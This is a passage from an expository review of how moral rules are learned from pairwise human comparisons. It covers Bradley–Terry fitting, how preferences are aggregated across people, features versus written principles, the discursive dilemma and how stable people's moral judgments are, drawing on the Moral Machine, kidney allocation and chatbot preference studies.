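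### How much average value can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how badly a method can do when its only data are comparisons. They measure its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means the method can achieve as little as a fifth of the best achievable average value.

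The lowest distortion any method can guarantee depends on β, the precision of people's answers. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the log-odds that a person chooses one outcome over another are β times the difference in value. The limit is (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) is a correction that shrinks to zero as β grows. For β = 10, that is a factor of about 5.

A case with two outcomes shows where the half comes from. Suppose 1% of people value Y at 1 and X at 0, while the other 99% value X at 0.002 and Y at 0. With β = 10, the majority chooses X 50.5% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the answers split almost exactly evenly. Yet the average value per person is 0.01 for Y and only about a fifth of that, 0.002, for X. If the majority's preference were very slightly stronger, X would be chosen more often than Y.

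The guarantee gets worse as people answer more precisely. People who hardly care reveal this in the pooled data only through their mistakes, and they make fewer mistakes when they answer more precisely.

Nash learning from human feedback, which resembles the maximal lotteries of voting theory, achieves the best guarantee. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train language models on fitted scores, does worse. Its distortion can be exponentially larger if the trained model has to stay close to the original, and it has no upper limit if the outputs that people compare aren't independent draws from the same distribution. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much value a typical system loses.

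### Two answers from the same person

One answer per person can still reveal the average under strong assumptions. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) represent each person by a list of weights on features, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, but require the squares of each person's weights to add up to 1. Someone who cares little about one feature must then care more about others, so answers to other questions provide information missing from the answers about X and Y.

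The method asks each person about a random combination of feature differences, which we can picture as an arrow. A person says yes to every arrow within 90 degrees of their own list of weights, so the average of those arrows points in the same direction as the weights. If each yes counts as its arrow and each no as zero, then

average of all the responses = *c* × average weights,

where *c* is a known number that depends only on how many features there are (1/π for two). The number of people needed grows in proportion to the number of features.

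One answer per person still doesn't show how much people disagree. Suppose the only features are age and whether a pedestrian is crossing legally. In one population, half the people want to spare the young, half want to spare the old, and nobody cares about the law. In another, half want to spare people crossing legally, half want to spare those crossing illegally, and nobody cares about age. Every question splits both populations 50–50. But a rule that favours the young would please half of the first population and upset the other half, while nobody in the second would mind it.

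Asking the same people a second question distinguishes the two populations. This example assumes that legality comes in degrees. In the first question, option 1 is much younger than option 2 and crossing slightly more legally. In the second, option 1 is still much younger but crossing slightly less legally. Half of the first population chooses option 1 both times, but nobody in the second population does.

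Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person are enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, even when people answer with Bradley–Terry noise. A researcher could then penalise inequality, for instance by subtracting half the standard deviation of people's values from the average. A plan with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 would score 0, while a plan with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 0.55.

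Learning the finer details from two answers per person could require an enormous number of people. One example is the fourth moment, a statistic that is sensitive to small groups with unusual weights. With 20 features and four answers per person, the number of people that the paper proves sufficient includes a factor of 20², or 400. With two answers per person, the factor is 21¹⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁸. A better method might need far fewer people, but for now "identifiable from two answers" means identifiable with unlimited data.

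Asking each person a single graded question, such as "Is A better than B by at least this much?", would also determine the whole distribution for almost any threshold. But the threshold has to mean the same thing to everyone, and people may differ in what they call "much better". All of these results assume that researchers can ask about any combination of feature differences. That wasn't possible in the Moral Machine, where only pedestrians could be shown jaywalking, not passengers.

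### Whose points are worth more

Even if researchers learned every person's scores exactly, they would still have to decide how one person's points compare with another's, because multiplying all of someone's scores by ten doesn't change what that person prefers.

One way to compare strength of preference between people is to assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size. Another is to use each person's reliability as the unit, as in the 70–30 example, where Y is better by 0.5 on average. A third is to set everyone's best outcome at 1 and their worst at 0. If X and Y are the only outcomes, every gap is then 1, and for the same people with the same preferences, X is better by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

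Each choice favours some people over others. Using reliability gives more weight to people who answer consistently, whether they care deeply or just find the question easy. Setting everyone's range to 1 gives equal weight to a person with a slightly longer wait at stake and a person with a life at stake. Researchers can collect evidence about who has more at stake, for example from health or income, but how much that should count is a moral question.

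The best-known argument for adding up people's scores is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Its two main assumptions are that society's preferences between risky prospects follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Society's values must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' values. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights, and doubling someone's scores while halving their weight leaves the sum unchanged.

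Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that adding up people's scores ignores whether they get a fair chance. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to the first patient produces the same expected total as flipping a coin, but many people think flipping the coin is better. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that being treated unfairly is bad for the second patient, so that patient's score should include it.

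Amartya Sen objected that the scores in Harsanyi's theorem represent people's preferences between gambles and need not measure how well off people are. A cautious person and a bold person might benefit equally from the same treatment but take different risks to get it.

A Bradley–Terry score reflects how reliably someone chooses between two outcomes, and the studies did not include choices between gambles. Harsanyi's theorem therefore does not justify adding up these scores unless that reliability matches people's attitudes to risk.

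### Equal weight, unequal say

Scaling every person's weights to the same overall size before averaging them might avoid the problem. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine how this would affect a minority under a version of Noothigattu and colleagues' system for self-driving cars. In their model, everyone in the majority shares one set of weights, everyone in the minority shares another, and the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction.

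A minority of 30% wins fewer than 30% of the disputed cases. The table applies the model to such a minority.

| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of those cases the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One-third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| Two-thirds | 21% |
| Five-sixths | 13% |

The average of two groups' weights lies closer to the larger group's, and it is disproportionately close when the two sets of weights point in nearly opposite directions. The minority therefore has the least influence when it disagrees most with the majority.

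Feffer and colleagues make everyone's weights the same size, so a minority can't overrule the majority by having larger weights, as it can in Noothigattu and colleagues' system. This also means that a minority with more at stake gets no extra say.

The result is worse for the minority if people report their weights strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true weights. For a 30% minority, Feffer and colleagues find that an equilibrium, where neither group could do better by changing its report, exists if the groups disagree on fewer than about 86% of cases. The majority then wins every dispute. Members of a group don't need to coordinate, but they need to know the group sizes and which way the average is leaning. Moral Machine visitors knew neither and answered questions instead of reporting weights,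 so the result for honest reports is more relevant to that dataset.

Two obvious alternatives give people no reason to lie in this model, but both have problems. If we take the median of each weight, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. A random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's weights, lets the minority win 30% of disputes on average. Critics object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen.

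### Who gains and who loses

Wojtowicz and colleagues connect random dictatorship to ordinary pooled fitting. They measure how much value a person gets from a program's choices compared with tossing a coin on every question. Suppose a program chooses at random, using the probabilities from a pooled Bradley–Terry fit on features. By this measure, each person does exactly as well on average as they would if the program picked a random participant for each question and copied that person's answer. This holds if the program faces the same mix of questions as the survey and people's values are weighted sums of the features.

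In the 70–30 population, such a program would choose X 51.7% of the time and do slightly worse than a coin toss. Always choosing Y would do better than a coin toss by 0.25 points per decision. A program that always picks the outcome with the higher score, as Freedman and colleagues' kidney program does when it breaks ties, would choose X every time and do worse than a coin toss by 0.25 points per decision.

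To see how much this matters in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each person in four datasets. They then calculated how much of the best possible average gain a random dictatorship would lose.

| Dataset | Average size of the majority | Share of the gain lost | New answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83% | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 80% | 26.0% | 74.5% |
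| Food donations | 76% | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 70.5% | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is smallest where people agree most. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature should count for or against someone and differed over how much. In the Moral Machine and chatbot data, they often disagreed on the direction as well. None of the four datasets seems to contain the extreme case, where a small group has a lot at stake and the majority is nearly indifferent.

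The kidney result is the most trustworthy because each person answered about 400 questions. The food data come from only 19 people, with 45 answers each. The Moral Machine figure needs even more caution, although the researchers used only visitors with 100 to 500 answers. In a sample of 200 of these visitors, the fitted weights gave worse probabilities for new answers than a constant 50–50 prediction (an average penalty of 1.005, against 0.693). Errors in the weights make people look more different than they are, so some of the 41.8% is probably noise. All four percentages also use reliability as the unit for comparing people.

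An average can hide large losses for some people. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked at how each of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data fared. Some did worse than they would have with a coin toss under each of three rules: the one with the highest average, the pooled fit and the random dictatorship. When people's choices were nearly free of noise, the random dictatorship spread its benefits most evenly in all four datasets, so its lower average comes with some gain in equality.

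The researchers also tried maximising the average while guaranteeing every person a minimum, which amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In the chatbot data, protecting a few people accounted for most of the resulting drop in everyone else's average. Researchers can't apply this rule to pooled comparisons, which don't show who would fall below the minimum.

Setting the minimum at the value of a coin toss has an advantage that the researchers don't mention. Checking whether someone does better than a coin toss requires only that person's own scores, so nobody has to decide how one person's points compare with another's. But if more than one rule passes the test, choosing between them does require that decision.

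## Turning scores into a rule for new cases: features, principles and reasons

A hospital or a self-driving car will mostly face outcomes that no survey included. Separate scores for the tested outcomes don't cover these, so researchers usually learn weights for the features of outcomes, which they can use to score any new combination of the same features.

### From scores to weights

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, model choices in the Moral Machine using features of each outcome. They start with 24 numbers per outcome, which count the survivors of each type and record facts such as how many of them crossed on a red light. A fixed grid of zeros and ones converts these numbers into 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features, and the Bradley–Terry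 formula turns the scores into probabilities of being chosen.

The researchers had to fill in the grid before they fitted anything, and their choices settled several moral questions. Being a doctor adds the same amount to a woman's score as to a man's, and a third child adds as much as the first. A feature without a row in the grid, such as whether a victim has children at home, can't affect the score.

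In return, the weights can be estimated from fewer answers. Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors. They fitted several models to the first eight answers from groups of 4 to 128 people, then predicted each person's other five. When everyone shared one set of weights, models that weighted features predicted better than models that weighted individual characters. The most accurate model gave each person their own weights but assumed that these vary around a group average.

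The model uses the group average to estimate weights that a person's eight answers don't settle. It also learns which weights are correlated. If people who put a high value on infants also put a high value on pregnant women, an answer about one changes the estimate for the other. This is sensible statistics, but it means that the weight assigned to a person for something they never faced is mostly a guess from other people's answers. Kim and colleagues call the group average a "group norm", which overstates what it measures, since nobody asked the 99 Danes in one of their samples what Danes in general ought to do.

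Weights can also leave gaps between the values that a survey tested. The kidney survey's patients were either 30 or 70. With the table's apparent misprints corrected, being 70 multiplies a patient's strength by 0.089, and having cancer in remission multiplies it by 0.291. If a healthy light drinker of 50 and a light drinker of 30 with cancer in remission need the same kidney, these weights don't determine who should get it, because the survey didn't test the effect of being 50.

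| How age counts | Strength at 50 | Predicted share choosing the 50-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 0.298 | 51% |
| Only being over 65 counts | 1 | 77% |
| Only being over 40 counts | 0.089 | 23% |

All three versions fit the survey's 28 comparisons equally well. A program that treats age as an ordinary number will pick the top row, even though nobody decided it should.

Acts described in ordinary sentences have no obvious list of features, so a learner may have to rely on similarity instead. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, study learners that receive moral scores for some acts and predict the scores of other acts from their similarity to the scored ones. In the simplest case, with one scored act, the prediction is the known score times the similarity. If stealing sweets scores −2 and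 the learner sets its similarity to taking a colleague's lunch at 0.8, it predicts −1.6 for taking the lunch. If the learner gives more weight to the difference between sweets and lunch and sets the similarity at 0.1, it predicts −0.2.

Wynn and colleagues gave learners similarity judgments from people and from several language models. The more closely a learner's similarity judgments matched people's, the fewer harmful acts it chose while learning and the better it did on acts it had not seen. The learners received scores, which contain more information than comparisons, but their performance still depended on having the right similarity judgments.

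### Finding the missing terms

A model's mistakes may show which features it is missing. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, looked for such mistakes in models of about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions where an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted four simple equations and a neural network to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

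| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every character has the same value | 57.1% |
| One value for people, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate value for each of the 20 characters | 73.2% |
| The same, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The neural network can combine the facts of a dilemma in almost any way, so its accuracy is a rough estimate of the best any model could do, which is well below 100% because visitors disagreed. The best equation is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate, but its predictions are far off in some dilemmas. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path while a cat crosses legally in the other lane. About 78% of visitors saved the woman, but the equation predicted 41%, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference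 in value between a pregnant woman and a cat. In another, a man is in the car's path and a boy is in the other lane. Only 11% saved the man, but the equation predicted 42%.

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that other considerations count for less once a dilemma is plainly about people against animals, or old against young. They added six terms marking the website's own types of dilemma, which raised the equation's accuracy to 77.1%. Visitors to the website never saw these labels.

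That is a real discovery about how people judge these dilemmas, but it's awkward as a rule for new ones. The website's categories don't settle whether the people-against-animals term applies when a man with his dog faces two cats. The researchers also noticed that the preference for people weakened when all the people were criminals, so the new term needs an exception, which may need exceptions of its own.

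Smaller studies would probably not have revealed the problem, because the neural network outperformed the simple equations only with more than about 100,000 decisions. With as many answers as a large laboratory experiment collects, the equations did very well.

### A child for six adults, or for any number

Even an equation that predicts every answer correctly may not be the principle people follow. Suppose every group in a survey has between one and five people, all of them either children or adults, and compare two principles:

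- A child counts as six adults. Spare the group with the higher total.
- Always spare the group with more children. Count adults only if the numbers of children are equal.

The two principles give the same answer to every question in the survey. Under the first, a group with more children gets a lead of at least six points from them, and the other group can make up at most five with adults. If the groups have the same number of children, both principles count the adults. The principles differ when the choice is between one child and seven adults, where the first spares the adults and the second spares the child.

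Any weight above five gives the same answers here as a weight of six. Adding groups of seven would distinguish a weight of six from strict priority, but not a weight of ten. However large the largest group in a survey, a heavy enough weight will give the same answers as strict priority on every case in that survey.

A car that never meets larger groups can use either principle, but the choice matters for a health service deciding between a programme that saves 100 children and one that saves 10,000 adults. The first principle favours saving the adults, because it scores the programmes at 600 and 10,000, while the second ignores the adults and favours saving the children.

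Response times might help show whether someone weighs lives against each other or follows a strict priority. Among 1,727 American visitors to the Moral Machine, Kim and colleagues found that people took longer over dilemmas where the model scored the two sides nearly equal. Someone who counts a child as six adults should therefore find one child against five adults (6 to 5) harder than one child against one adult (6 to 1), while someone who always puts children first should find both equally easy. But the second person may also pause before letting five people die, so a slow answer is weak evidence of a close score.

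Larger groups don't help when two principles rely on features that always vary together. Suppose a survey lists each patient's age and how many years a kidney would add, and the years added are always 80 minus the patient's age. "Help whoever has had the least life so far" and "help whoever would gain the most years" then agree on every pair. To separate them, the survey would need a pair such as a 30-year-old with a weak heart who would gain 5 years and a 60-year-old who would gain 15. Hospitals will see such patients whether or not the survey included them.

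### Principles about the whole rule

In these examples, a better choice of cases would reveal the difference. For some principles, no case can reveal it, because they apply to a rule's whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si discuss three such principles. Egalitarianism requires that nobody end up with too little, proportionality requires that each group get a certain share, and equal treatment requires the same decision in cases that differ only in something like the patient's sex. None of these is a *separable principle*, meaning one whose verdict on a case doesn't depend on how other cases are decided.

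Their smallest example has two goods and two recipients. For instance, a clinic might have one dose of a drug on Monday and another on Tuesday, and two patients, Ana and Ben, who would benefit equally from either dose. The survey respondent cares mostly about equality (weight 0.9) but also slightly about benefiting her family (weight 0.1), and Ana is her cousin.

| Rule | Equality | Share going to family | Weighted total |
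|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses to Ana | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One dose each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both doses to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the survey, the respondent chooses who should get Monday's dose and, separately, who should get Tuesday's. Equality favours giving Monday's dose to Ana if Ben gets Tuesday's, and favours Ben just as strongly if Ana gets Tuesday's. The question about Monday doesn't specify who gets Tuesday's dose, so the two possibilities cancel and only her small preference for family remains. She therefore leans towards Ana on Monday and, for the same reason, on Tuesday. A model that scores each decision separately fits her answers perfectly but recommends giving Ana both doses, which she values at 0.10, compared with 0.95 for giving one dose to each.

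Neither more answers nor a better model would reveal the weight on equality. Flanigan and Si prove that when a principle's verdicts balance out exactly like this, the comparisons are compatible with any weight on it from zero up to, but not including, one. A heavier weight on equality leaves less for family, so the answers favour Ana less strongly, but a noisier respondent would produce the same pattern.

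The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every possible outcome of the other cases. But someone who has just given Monday's dose to Ana might remember that and give Tuesday's to Ben. Equality would then affect the answers, and a researcher who expected this could check for it by changing the order of the questions. One who expected only separable principles would probably treat the switch as noise.

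Proportionality can be misrepresented as well as lost. Suppose another respondent thinks Ana should get 55% of the doses and Ben 45%, and measures a rule's badness as the sum of squared differences from these shares. The badness is 0.005 for giving them one dose each, 0.405 for giving both to Ana, and 0.605 for giving both to Ben. This respondent therefore prefers the equal split, despite thinking Ana should get more.

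On Monday, if Ben is getting the other dose, choosing Ana reduces the badness by 0.600. If Ana is getting the other dose, choosing Ben reduces it by 0.400. Averaging the two cases gives Ana an advantage of 0.1, and the same is true on Tuesday. A standard model again fits the answers exactly, but it treats the slight unevenness of the respondent's target as a general preference for Ana and gives her both doses, although the respondent wanted a nearly even split.

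Principles of this kind can also produce cycles or other patterns that no set of scores fits. Some of the inconsistency that researchers find in moral comparisons may therefore come from people who have a coherent view of the whole rule but have to answer one case at a time.

### What people say they weigh

Flanigan and Si searched for signs of indecision in interviews from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). In those interviews, 20 Americans said which facts about a patient should matter in allocating kidneys, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices aloud. The patients differed in expected years gained, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

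Hardly anyone simply added up weighted features. Half of the participants used thresholds or other nonlinear scales. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering is "enormous in both situations", whether one child is bereaved or two. Four said that waiting time mattered mainly in the range of five to ten years, which they had heard was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Several ignored small differences. One compared years of life first and considered dependants only if the years were close.

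The weight participants gave a feature also depended on the other facts. Two participants said dependants mattered only if the children or the patient were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third pair than in the second because the patients in the third seemed more alike in other ways.

A linear weight on the number of dependants misdescribes someone who cares only whether a patient has any. It gives the step from none to one the same value as the step from one to two, so the fitted weight is too low for the first step and too high for the second. If one patient has four dependants and the other has none, it predicts four times the effect of one dependant, although for this person the effect is the same. Replacing the number with "has any dependants" fixes this, but only for people who think that way, and someone has to know who they are.

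The formula may still predict well, as separate linear weights for each person did in Wojtowicz and colleagues' kidney data. Most pairs are not close calls, so several different procedures will pick the same patient. Participants tended to say that weighing features best described what they did, though they could give only rough priorities and no numbers. But the formula may predict poorly for unusual patients, and predicting well elsewhere doesn't show that the weights explain the choice.

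The interviews also show that people can make the same choice for different reasons. Most participants wanted to help patients who had waited longer. Some said those patients needed a kidney more urgently, some said they had suffered longer on dialysis, and some said it was fair to serve the queue in order. These participants would disagree about a patient who had spent three years on dialysis before joining the list. Eight participants used age as a stand-in for life expectancy, so their answers about age may not apply to a young patient who would gain little from a transplant.

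These are people's own accounts, and people are sometimes wrong about why they chose something. Participants sometimes confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Four of them changed their minds about a feature during the interview, which suggests that the interview shaped some of the views they reported. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common any of these strategies is, but they are enough to show that thresholds and interactions occur, so researchers who use a model that rules them out need to justify that choice.

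### A ranking that left and right share

Pairwise comparisons work better for modest generalizations, such as whether two groups of people agree on which acts are worse, than for the more ambitious task of deriving a rule for a machine.

In psychology, moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and holds that liberals and conservatives weigh them differently. In February 2022 the polling company YouGov tested this with 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States. Each person saw six pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and said which in each pair was worse, or that the two were about the same. The 74 descriptions each showed a violation of one of the five foundations. For instance, an employee who lied to the boss about days off might be paired with a man who punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain.

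A version of the Bradley–Terry model gave each act a severity score, separately for the left and the right. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States. Even between Americans who called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative, the correlation was 0.82. In a second survey, 2,321 Americans compared abstract statements about what matters in morality, and the correlation between left and right was only 0.37, with a wide margin of error. People who describe their principles very differently seem to judge concrete wrongs in much the same way.

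This generalization is robust because it depends on little beyond what comparisons can provide. A correlation doesn't change if one set of scores has a different zero point or unit. Using many descriptions for each foundation also makes it less likely that one odd example produced the result.

But this generalization is about people, and it carries over less easily to new acts. The foundation that an act violates explained only 38% of the variation in severity in Britain and 31% in the United States, so knowing that a new act is disloyal would not help much in predicting how bad people will think it is. The descriptions also avoided openly political subjects, where left and right might agree less. And two groups' averages can be highly correlated even when people within each group disagree a lot.

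### The same verdicts for different reasons

Reasons can be lost even when researchers know who gave which answer. Suppose a committee of three must give a kidney to either X, a heavy drinker who would gain more years of life, or Y, a light drinker who has waited longer. All three members think X should get it only if the extra years outweigh the shorter wait, and only if past drinking should not count.

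| | The extra years outweigh the shorter wait | Past drinking should not count | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | X |
| Second member | Yes | No | Y |
| Third member | No | Yes | Y |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Y |

A majority accepts each of two claims that together favour X, but a majority also chooses Y. This conflict is called the *discursive dilemma*, and it is a problem in judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can combine its members' views on connected questions. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always avoid such conflicts if it gives everyone an equal say and decides every claim by the same rule, based only on people's views on that claim.

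A pairwise survey collects only the last column. Suppose a second committee's first member agrees with the first member above, while the other two both say that the extra years do not outweigh the wait and that drinking should not count. This committee's members also choose X, Y and Y. Then a new patient arrives who is just like X but drinks lightly, so drinking is no longer an issue. The first committee prefers the new patient to Y by two votes to one, because its second member objected only to X's drinking. The second committee still prefers Y by two to one. Because the two committees' earlier choices were identical, no analysis of those choices could have predicted this disagreement.

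Asking for reasons would let a researcher tell the committees apart, but the researcher would still have to decide what rule to draw from the first one. If the rule follows the majority's reasons, X gets the kidney, even though two of the three members chose Y. If it follows the verdicts, Y gets the kidney, and a hospital that publishes its reasons will struggle to explain why.

### Principles written as sentences

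A language model can propose reasons for a set of choices in plain English, which may avoid the need for a fixed list of features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for compressing comparisons into a short "constitution" of written principles. A language model suggests principles that would explain each choice in a sample of pairs. The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts people's choices, and drops those that predict poorly. The aim is for a language model to reproduce as many of the original choices as possible from the remaining principles. Most of the data so far are comparisons between chatbot replies, but the method isn't specific to them.

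The lists are readable, and a person can object to a sentence more easily than to a weight of 0.291. But some of the sentences generalize badly. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) quotes an instruction to prefer the reply that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. This may fully explain one choice without helping to predict any of the others.

A broader principle can misstate the reason for a preference. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asked the user to rephrase in English. A longer reply named the two unfamiliar words and asked for more context. The annotator preferred the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, the obvious principle to extract would be that detail is good.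 Both principles fit this choice, but they would lead to different judgments of a long, rude reply.

Even the right principles don't make a rule without a method for combining them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used six language models to extract constitutions, or lists of principles, from three collections of chatbot comparisons. They then applied each constitution in different ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a reply. In another, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. With the same principles, these two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, when chance agreement would be 50%. The first method matched people's choices 64.5% of the time, and the second matched them 60.7% of the time.

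Part of the language model's lead may come from its own preferences. When principles are vague or conflict, those preferences can determine which principles count, so some of the accuracy comes from the model rather than the constitution. Clifford and colleagues tested this by discarding weak principles early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they had failed. The majority vote then rose to 64.6%, almost level with the language model at 65.5%, and the two agreed on 78% of pairs. Better principles reduced the problem, but more than a fifth of the decisions still depended on how the principles were applied.

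Different readers also interpret the sentences differently. When two language models both classified one of the original principles as applicable to a pair, they gave the same answer about which reply it favoured about 72% of the time. The same model asked twice gave the same answer about 80% of the time, so some of the disagreement is noise and some is a difference in interpretation.

"Children matter more than adults" is a natural summary of the answers in the earlier survey, and it is true under both principles. But it leaves open whether one child outweighs seven adults, so a language model that applies it to such a case will have to supply the answer itself.

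The method also can't find a principle that never affected a choice. If both replies are always safe, comparing them won't show that people care about safety. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for choosing between replies with what a different group said when asked how AI should behave in general. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the general answers, and words related to safety appeared in 2.5% and 10.7%.

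They therefore built a constitution of ten principles, five from annotators' written reasons and five from people's general statements. Of 51 people who saw it beside one extracted from choices alone, 41 preferred it for themselves and 40 for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they agreed with the two sets about equally. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge a constitution as a whole. Because half of the new constitution came from general statements, the result can't show how much the annotators' reasons contributed. The researchers also accept that several constitutions may still explain the same choices equally well.

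## Checking the result and asking for more than comparisons

A rule can reproduce most of the answers it was fitted to and still be wrong. Researchers can test it by asking the same people the same questions again, using the rule to predict answers left out of the fitting and answers about kinds of cases the survey didn't cover, and showing people the finished rule.

### Asking again

No rule can agree with people more often than they agree with themselves, so it makes sense to measure people's consistency first. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online workers which of two patients should get a kidney, 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and their features in a different order so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

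In the larger of the two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On three pairs that the researchers had chosen as easy, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

The remaining 12% to 14% understates how often two answers differ. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, two of their answers will differ about 24% of the time. The average is lower, roughly 20%, because people varied a lot. The measure also makes people with no view look more consistent than they are, because a coin tossed six times lands on its more frequent side 66% of the time on average, not 50%.

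Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people, eight features per patient and three to five sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient was ahead on several features. In both studies, people changed their answers most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, so a changed answer on a close pair isn't evidence against the fitted weights.

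Sacrificial dilemmas give similar figures. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six cases in which someone could cause one death to save several others. People rated each act on a seven-point scale, from definitely should be done to definitely should not, and rated it again about a week later. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". This was least common (8%) for a surgeon who could kill a patient for organs, and most common (20%) for diverting poisonous gas away from five workers and towards one. Across the six dilemmas, 54% of people crossed the midpoint at least once.

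### Ninety per cent accurate

The usual test of a fitted model is whether it predicts answers held back from the fitting. This test detects models that have memorised the survey, but it is much worse at detecting models with the wrong principle.

Suppose 80% of a survey's questions are easy, and people give their usual answer to these 99% of the time. The other 20% are hard, and people give their usual answer 86% of the time. A program that knew everyone's usual answers would be right in

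0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 96% of cases.

A program with a mistaken principle might give the usual answer to every easy question but to only half of the hard ones. It would then be right in

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 89% of cases.

The rule does no better than chance on the hard questions, and people don't need a rule for the easy ones, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers should at least report accuracy separately for questions that divide people.

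Boerstler and colleagues fitted models that were about 90% accurate. They then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in the larger study. Two models of the same person from different days agreed on 80% of the pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people.

Some of this disagreement comes from the method. To find out how much, the researchers simulated a respondent who always follows a fixed list of priorities: the longer wait first, then more elderly dependants, then more years gained, and so on. Two models fitted to different sessions of this respondent's answers agreed on 89% of all possible pairs. So with 60 answers per session, the models disagree on about 11% of pairs even when the respondent is perfectly consistent, and the changes that real people make add roughly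 another nine percentage points. A weighted-sum model of the simulated respondent would also include a weight for every feature, although this respondent never weighs one feature against another.

### New kinds of case, and the rule as a whole

Hiding answers at random tests a rule only on the kinds of case it was fitted to. A stricter test is to hide all the answers about one kind of case. Researchers could fit a rule to judgments about groups of one to three people and use it to predict the answers about groups of four and five, or fit it to judgments about patients aged 30 and 70 and predict the answers about patients aged 50. Accurate predictions would show that the rule holds for the new cases, though not necessarily beyond them, and inaccurate ones would show that it doesn't.

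It helps to have two rival models and ask about pairs on which they disagree, because every answer then counts against one of them. Such pairs are easy to find. If two models disagree on a fifth of all pairs, as the models from different sessions did, four out of five randomly chosen questions would not help decide between them.

People also need to see a rule's overall effects, because judgments of single cases can't reveal a principle about the whole pattern. Someone who chose the younger patient every time may still object to a kidney program that matches the most preferred patients nearly twice as often as the least preferred. A researcher could show people those matching rates and ask whether they accept them. But people approve of rules easily, especially when the description is vague, so a second group should see a rule with its weights shuffled. If that rule is almost as popular,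 the approval of the real one means little.

### Slips, lessons and unsettled views

If a changed answer is a slip, the rule should follow the person's usual answer, and asking more than once helps identify it. Someone who slips 14% of the time will get the majority of three answers wrong only about 5% of the time. If people change their answers because they have learned something, their earlier answers are out of date, so the rule should give more weight to recent ones. If they have no settled view, the rule has nothing to match on that question. It could decide on other grounds or refer the case to a person, and letting people report indecision would help identify such cases.

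A third round of questions can partly separate these explanations. Suppose each answer is an independent draw from a person's fixed odds, either because they slip or because they have no settled view. Then, on average, half of the people who switched between the first and second rounds will switch back in the third, because the answer that differs from the other two is as likely to be the first as the second. If people switched for a lasting reason, hardly any will switch back.

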